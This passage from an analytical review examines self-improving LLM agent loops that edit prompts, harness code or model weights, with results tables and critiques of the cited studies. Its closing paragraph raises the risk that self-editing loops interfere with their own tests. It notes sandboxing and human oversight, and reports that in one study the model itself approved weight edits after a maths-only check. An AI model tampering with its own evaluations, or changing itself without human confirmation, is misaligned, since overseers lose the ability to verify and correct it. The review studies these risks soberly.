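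Their survey of 45 self-improving systems also found that 69% relied on targets that software can check, such as tests or exact answers. There is much less evidence about what happens over repeated rounds when success is harder to check.

#### Learned adaptation policies

*Meta-TTL* is a more direct test because only text changes in its main experiments. It trains the proposer's instructions, which the researchers call a self-improvement policy, on one group of tasks and then uses them on others. During training, it keeps new instructions if they help the proposer improve the solver over several attempts.

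The score gives more weight to later attempts. If J(k) is the reward on attempt k, J_max is the highest possible reward, and there are K attempts, the score is:

[1 × J(1) + 2 × J(2) + … + K × J(K)] / [(1 + 2 + … + K) × J_max]

With six attempts, the last therefore counts six times as much as the first. The solver was Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5 was the proposer in every method that used a separate model for that role. These are the results on games, websites and a customer-service area that the training did not include:

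| Test | Unchanged prompt | Untrained instructions | Best other method | Trained instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text adventures | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
| Two websites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Telecom customer service | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

This is good evidence that better instructions can make a proposer more effective, including on unfamiliar tasks. Training cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark. In the text adventures, the advantage over other methods grew during the session. But each session had only six attempts at the same game, or three in the other tests, so these results aren't evidence of what would happen over dozens of rounds.

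Some of the learned instructions address the risk of losing earlier gains. Under one of them, once the agent has a good strategy, the proposer should "place uncertain tests where failure sacrifices as little reliable score as possible".

### Rollback and no-regression rules

Rollback is a more mechanical way to protect earlier gains. The 2048 experiment doesn't show how much rollback contributed, but the second phase of the RELAI study shows why it matters. Every new candidate from Meta Harness scored worse than the existing agent, but the final agent still included one of them. The final agent succeeded in 26 of 44 trials, while the existing agent had succeeded in 30. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no good reason to replace the existing agent.

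The Hyperagents experiments also support keeping earlier versions. The full system stored them in an archive and could build on any of them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new version replaced the last, the median test score fell from 0.710 to 0 in paper review and from 0.372 to 0.116 in robot rewards. The archive also lets the system explore several directions at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of rollback alone.

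Rollback can't help a loop find its next improvement, and it is only as reliable as the scores used to choose which version to restore.

A no-regression rule, like the one in RELAI-VCL, is stricter because it rejects any candidate that breaks a task the agent could already do, even if the candidate's total score is higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule also filters out narrow lessons. That seems doubtful when the tasks are unrelated, because a note about a web server is unlikely to break a task about file compression. They did not test RELAI-VCL without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

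The rule can also cause a stall by itself. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, and the outcomes are independent. If each task is run once, the agent has only a 35% chance of passing all ten after an edit that has no effect (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the rule counts a task as broken only when the agent fails it in both of two trials, the chance of passing rises to 90%. With 100 tasks, however, it falls to 37%, so the rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent learns to do more. The two-trial rule would also miss most partial losses. If an edit lowered the success rate on one task from 90% to 50%, the rule would detect the loss only a quarter of the time.

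More trials can reduce these errors, but they can't protect performance that the test doesn't measure. In Moser and colleagues' example, every update keeps all the fast successes and adds one more. Each update therefore passes even a perfectly accurate no-regression rule for the timed test, although it lowers the true score.

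## Editing code or weights instead of prompts

Noisy scores and narrow lessons affect any refinement loop, whether it edits prompts, code or weights. But the choice of which to edit determines how reliably the agent can use the loop's findings.

In the invented invoice example, the prompt tells the solver to add the payment terms to the invoice date. The solver reinterprets that instruction for every invoice and will sometimes get it wrong. A loop could instead write a short function that takes a date and a number of days and returns the due date. The function always gives the same result for the same inputs, and software can test it on thousands of dates without calling a model. However, a bug in it affects every invoice, and it fails on terms that nobody foresaw, such as "end of next month", which a model would probably understand.

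Code can also examine far more possibilities than a model can write out, as the search program with Claude's value functions did in 2048.

### Strategist

*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used both code and text to learn two games with GPT-3.5. In the Game of Pure Strategy (GOPS), two players secretly bid cards from their hands for a series of prizes. In Avalon, a hidden minority of evil players tries to sabotage missions while everyone talks and votes.

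For choosing moves, the model writes a Python value function that estimates how well each player is doing. An early one for GOPS adds a player's points so far to the total of the cards left in hand. For conversation, the model writes a plain-text list of questions that the agent answers before it speaks, such as which players it suspects of being evil and why.

The loop keeps every version in a tree and repeats four steps:

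1. Software picks an earlier strategy and finds the positions in its games where the value function's estimate was furthest from what a deeper search found.
2. The model reads descriptions of these positions and proposes improvements, which go into a queue.
3. Software picks one idea and one strategy, and the model applies the idea to the strategy.
4. The new strategy plays against the best ones so far. The result updates its own score and the score of the idea.

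To choose an idea, the software adds a bonus for ideas it has rarely tried:

priority = z + c√(ln N / n)

Here z is the average improvement the idea has produced, n is the number of times the loop has used it, N is the total number of uses across all ideas, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1 and N = 20, an idea with an average gain of 0.5 over ten uses has a priority of 1.05. An idea with a gain of 0.3 from a single use has a priority of 2.03, so the loop tries it next.

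During play, Monte Carlo tree search uses the value function to choose moves, as in the 2048 experiment. In GOPS, functions also gained more from extra search after 20 or 40 rounds of improvement than the original did.

Light and colleagues compared their loop with other methods of searching for strategies, giving each the same number of attempts. The last two columns show how much the conversation guides improved on a scale from −2 to 2. Merlin is a player on the good side who knows who is evil and must hide that knowledge, and the Assassin is an evil player who tries to identify Merlin.

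| Search method | GOPS, points ahead | Avalon, win rate | Merlin's guide | Assassin's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the best of the last batch | −0.54 | 47% | +0.62 | +1.81 |
| Improve the best few so far | 0.09 | 50% | +0.49 | +1.82 |
| Same, with written reflection first | −0.48 | 55% | +0.37 | +1.89 |
| Strategist | 1.5 | 59% | +0.88 | +1.98 |

Strategist came first in every column, but its lead in Avalon is well within the reported uncertainty of 11 points. Every method improved the guides a lot, so text worked well for conversation, where no simple program could replace it.

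With equal numbers of practice games (320 in GOPS and 160 in Avalon), Strategist also beat two reinforcement learning methods. In Avalon, it won 38% of games compared with 30% for a method based on AlphaGo, and 44% compared with 33% for DeepRole. But 160 or 320 games is very few for training a neural network, and Light and colleagues found that the trained networks improved with more.

Ten people then played 30 games of Avalon, each with five Strategist agents. The people won 36.7% of the time and the agents 33.3%. Light and colleagues call this comparable to human play, but with only 30 games the margin of error is about 17 points. Avalon is also a team game, and the human's teammates were all Strategist agents, so the agents contributed to the human wins.

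No version of the system used written advice in place of the value function, so the experiments don't show that code is better than text for choosing moves. The tests used only GPT-3.5, and no one seems to have repeated them with a newer model.

### Rewriting the harness

An agent that writes code can also edit the program that runs it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had two tools and let it modify its own code for 80 iterations, with the underlying model fixed. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead. It keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, including weaker ones that might lead to better ones.

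The success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini solving the tasks. The same benchmark scores guided the search, so luck may have inflated these figures somewhat. Later systems refined the search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, considers how productive all of a version's descendants are.

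#### Self-Harness

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models improve their own harnesses. The software groups failed attempts by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The loop tests every edit on two sets of tasks. It accepts an edit that raises the score on at least one set without lowering it on the other, then merges the accepted edits.

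| Overall pass rate, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (64 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (100) | AppWorld (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

The loop uses scores on the second set of tasks to accept or reject edits, so this is a selection set, and the gains are probably somewhat too high. The paper calls the set "held-out" because the proposer never reads the attempts on it. Selection can't explain a rise of 40 points on 180 tasks, but it could easily explain the smallest gain, GLM-5's rise from 32 to 33 successes in 66 attempts on the second set of SWE-bench tasks.

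Self-Harness is also weaker evidence for editing code than its name suggests. The final harnesses for MiniMax and Qwen on Terminal-Bench contained seven new edits. Five were ordinary instructions, such as to create the required output file early. The other two used code to decide when to show the model another instruction, for instance after 50 tool calls. This is useful because the model no longer has to notice that it is stuck, but it still has to follow the instruction.

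#### AutoSaddler

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, with training, selection and test tasks drawn from different groups, such as different software projects. In each round, a coding agent investigates failed attempts and writes a patch. If the patch helps on the same small batch of tasks, the loop scores it on a separate selection set. All methods used Claude Opus 4.6, and the table shows test results averaged over three runs of each final harness.

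| Test (tasks) | Original harness | GEPA | Meta Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2, a simulated smartphone (300) | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (237) | 37.3% | 42.5% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (40) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

AutoSaddler's lead over GEPA can't be attributed to editing code alone, because AutoSaddler also diagnoses failures more thoroughly and chooses patches differently. When Park and colleagues removed the rules that steer it towards different kinds of patches, text made up 91.5% of the patches and the GAIA2 score was 56.9%, five points below the full system. But a second optimisation run of the full system reached only 58.6%, so much of the gap could be chance.

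In a more direct comparison of the patches themselves, code patches and text patches fixed failures about equally often (55% and 58%), but the regression rate was 8% for code and 17% for text. One reason may be that a new tool affects only the tasks that use it, while the model reads a new instruction on every task. Another possible reason is that AutoSaddler writes code patches first and text patches later, so the two kinds started from different harnesses and dealt with different failures.

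A single code edit can also harm performance on many tasks. When Park and colleagues removed the selection set and the review of past patches, one patch added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of its normal messaging tool. The agent then failed 22% of the tasks it had previously solved, up from 8%. This variant scored 50.6% on the test, below the original harness.

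### Training the model as well

Training changes how well the solver carries out a plan, which better advice often can't. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) combines training with written notes. Its agent, based on Qwen3-4B, starts without the game's rules. It writes a rulebook and a strategy playbook from its attempts and updates the rules every five episodes. Reinforcement learning also adjusts its weights according to whether it wins.

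On small boards (5 × 5 or 6 × 6), success rates reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, where the player must avoid holes in the ice. The untrained model, when given the true rules, won 26% of Minesweeper games and 79% of Frozen Lake games.

The notes were necessary in this setup. Without a rulebook, training barely improved the agent at Minesweeper. With a rulebook that the agent wrote once and never revised, its play improved briefly and then got worse. But Wang and colleagues didn't test an untrained model with an evolving rulebook and playbook, so the experiment doesn't show how much notes alone would achieve.

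A transfer test comes closest. A model trained on Frozen Lake learned Minesweeper through notes alone, with its weights frozen. It reached 46.9%, far above the untrained model's score when given the true rules. Training on one game apparently made the model better at reasoning about another or at using notes, but it's hard to say which without the missing comparison.

#### Training a model to revise

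*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did separate the parts. It uses programming contests, where a program can pass the few published tests and still fail the hidden ones. Its revising agent gives the model up to 16 attempts. If a program fails a published test, the agent shows the model the error. If the program passes them all, the model must still look for mistakes, and the agent stops early only after eight passing versions in a row.

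They then trained the model on 4,500 problems, including examples of its own earlier programs to revise. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-2507 on 167 problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Weights | One attempt | With the revising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with revision examples | 70.4% | 76.0% |

With its original weights, the small model gained 8.6 points from the revising agent, which made several attempts per problem. Training with revision examples added another 4.7 points, so about two thirds of the total gain of 13.3 required no change to the weights.

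On another set of problems, a round of revision by the trained model turned a correct program into a wrong one only 0.5% of the time. Fu and colleagues give no such figure for the untrained model, so it isn't clear that training made these errors rare. The trained model also wrote about 17,600 tokens per round, up from 10,300, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

### A model that edits its own weights

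Training normally uses an algorithm to calculate each change to the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had the model choose the changes itself. In November 2026 they reported that Qwen3.5-27B had made itself 6.6 percentage points more accurate on maths problems it had never seen.

In each session, the model gets its graded answers to practice problems and a Python environment in which it can read and replace its weights. It can run itself up to 20 times to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems or to inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The software blocks ordinary training. It tests a proposed edit on 256 reserved problems before the model decides whether to submit it.

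In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew or never settled on an edit. The other three edits had these results on 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, where the original model scored 57.2%:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Held-out gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one setting by 3.0 in seven layers | 2.5 | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Weaken or reverse one pattern in the last layer's output | 6.6 | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
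| 8 | Raise the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in all 48 layers that have it | 2.5 | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The largest gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for three submissions. But it probably came from fewer cut-off answers rather than better mathematics. The original model often found the answer and then repeated itself until it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. The edit reduced the share of answers cut off this way from 33.6% to 26.1%, enough to account for the whole gain. The experiments compared edited weights only with unedited ones, so they don't show whether a simpler fix, such as a prompt telling the model to stop once it has an answer, would have worked as well.

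Fan and colleagues also write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so later edits didn't build on earlier ones, and three unrelated edits will come in rising order of accuracy by chance one time in six. The first and last edits scored the same on the reserved problems, although one gained 0.5 points and the other 6.6.

Smaller models did much worse. The 2B model made no edit, and the 4B model withdrew its edits after they reduced its score to zero in every test. The 9B model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a drop in accuracy.

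### Text, code and weights compared

| | Text | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding a change | Mostly attempts at tasks | Attempts, plus a capable coding agent | Usually a training run; direct edits took a few hours on one GPU |
| Cost of using it | Extra tokens on every call | Often small, though search takes computing time | None directly, but a trained model may write longer answers |
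| Data | Often tens to hundreds of scored tasks | Similar, or simulated games | Usually thousands of problems or games |
| Persistence | While the text is in the prompt | While the code is in use | In every use of that model |
| Readability | Anyone can read it, but the effect is uncertain | Programmers can read and test it | Hard to interpret, even when the change is small |
| Typical damage | Conflicting or overly narrow advice | A bug that affects every task it touches | Loss of unrelated abilities, or of all of them |

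The difference in how much data the methods need is clearest when attempts are scarce. GEPA and MEMO needed far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning to reach similar or better average scores, though reinforcement learning still scored higher on some tasks.

Text and code can also move to another model. AutoSaddler's harness, developed with Claude Opus 4.6, raised the GAIA2 score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points. A weight edit works only in the model it was made for, and only people with access to the weights can make one.

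Being able to read prompts and code doesn't make them fully transparent. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), which describes a method for choosing the tasks a harness loop learns from, points out that no direct signal shows whether an edit has resolved a weakness. A person reading the edit can't tell directly either. When a system also trains the model, its notes are also incomplete. For example, the *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* playbook shows the strategy the agent wrote down, but not what training changed.

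Fan and colleagues argue that their edits are easy to inspect because each is a short program that people can read and reverse. This is an advantage over ordinary training, which adjusts huge numbers of weights without explanation. But an overseer who knows that a setting rose by 0.5 in 48 layers still knows little about how the model will behave.

Edits to prompts, code and weights can all be undone if someone keeps the old version and notices the damage. Damage is hardest to notice with weights, because changing them can affect tasks unrelated to the one being tested. The damage can also last, as it did in one of the S³Gym games.

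Loops that edit code or weights also need stronger restrictions, since they could interfere with their own tests. AutoSaddler can't access the evaluation code or benchmark data, and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox under human oversight. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety and performance, then having a person confirm it. In their own experiments, however, the model made the final decision after a check that measured only accuracy in maths.
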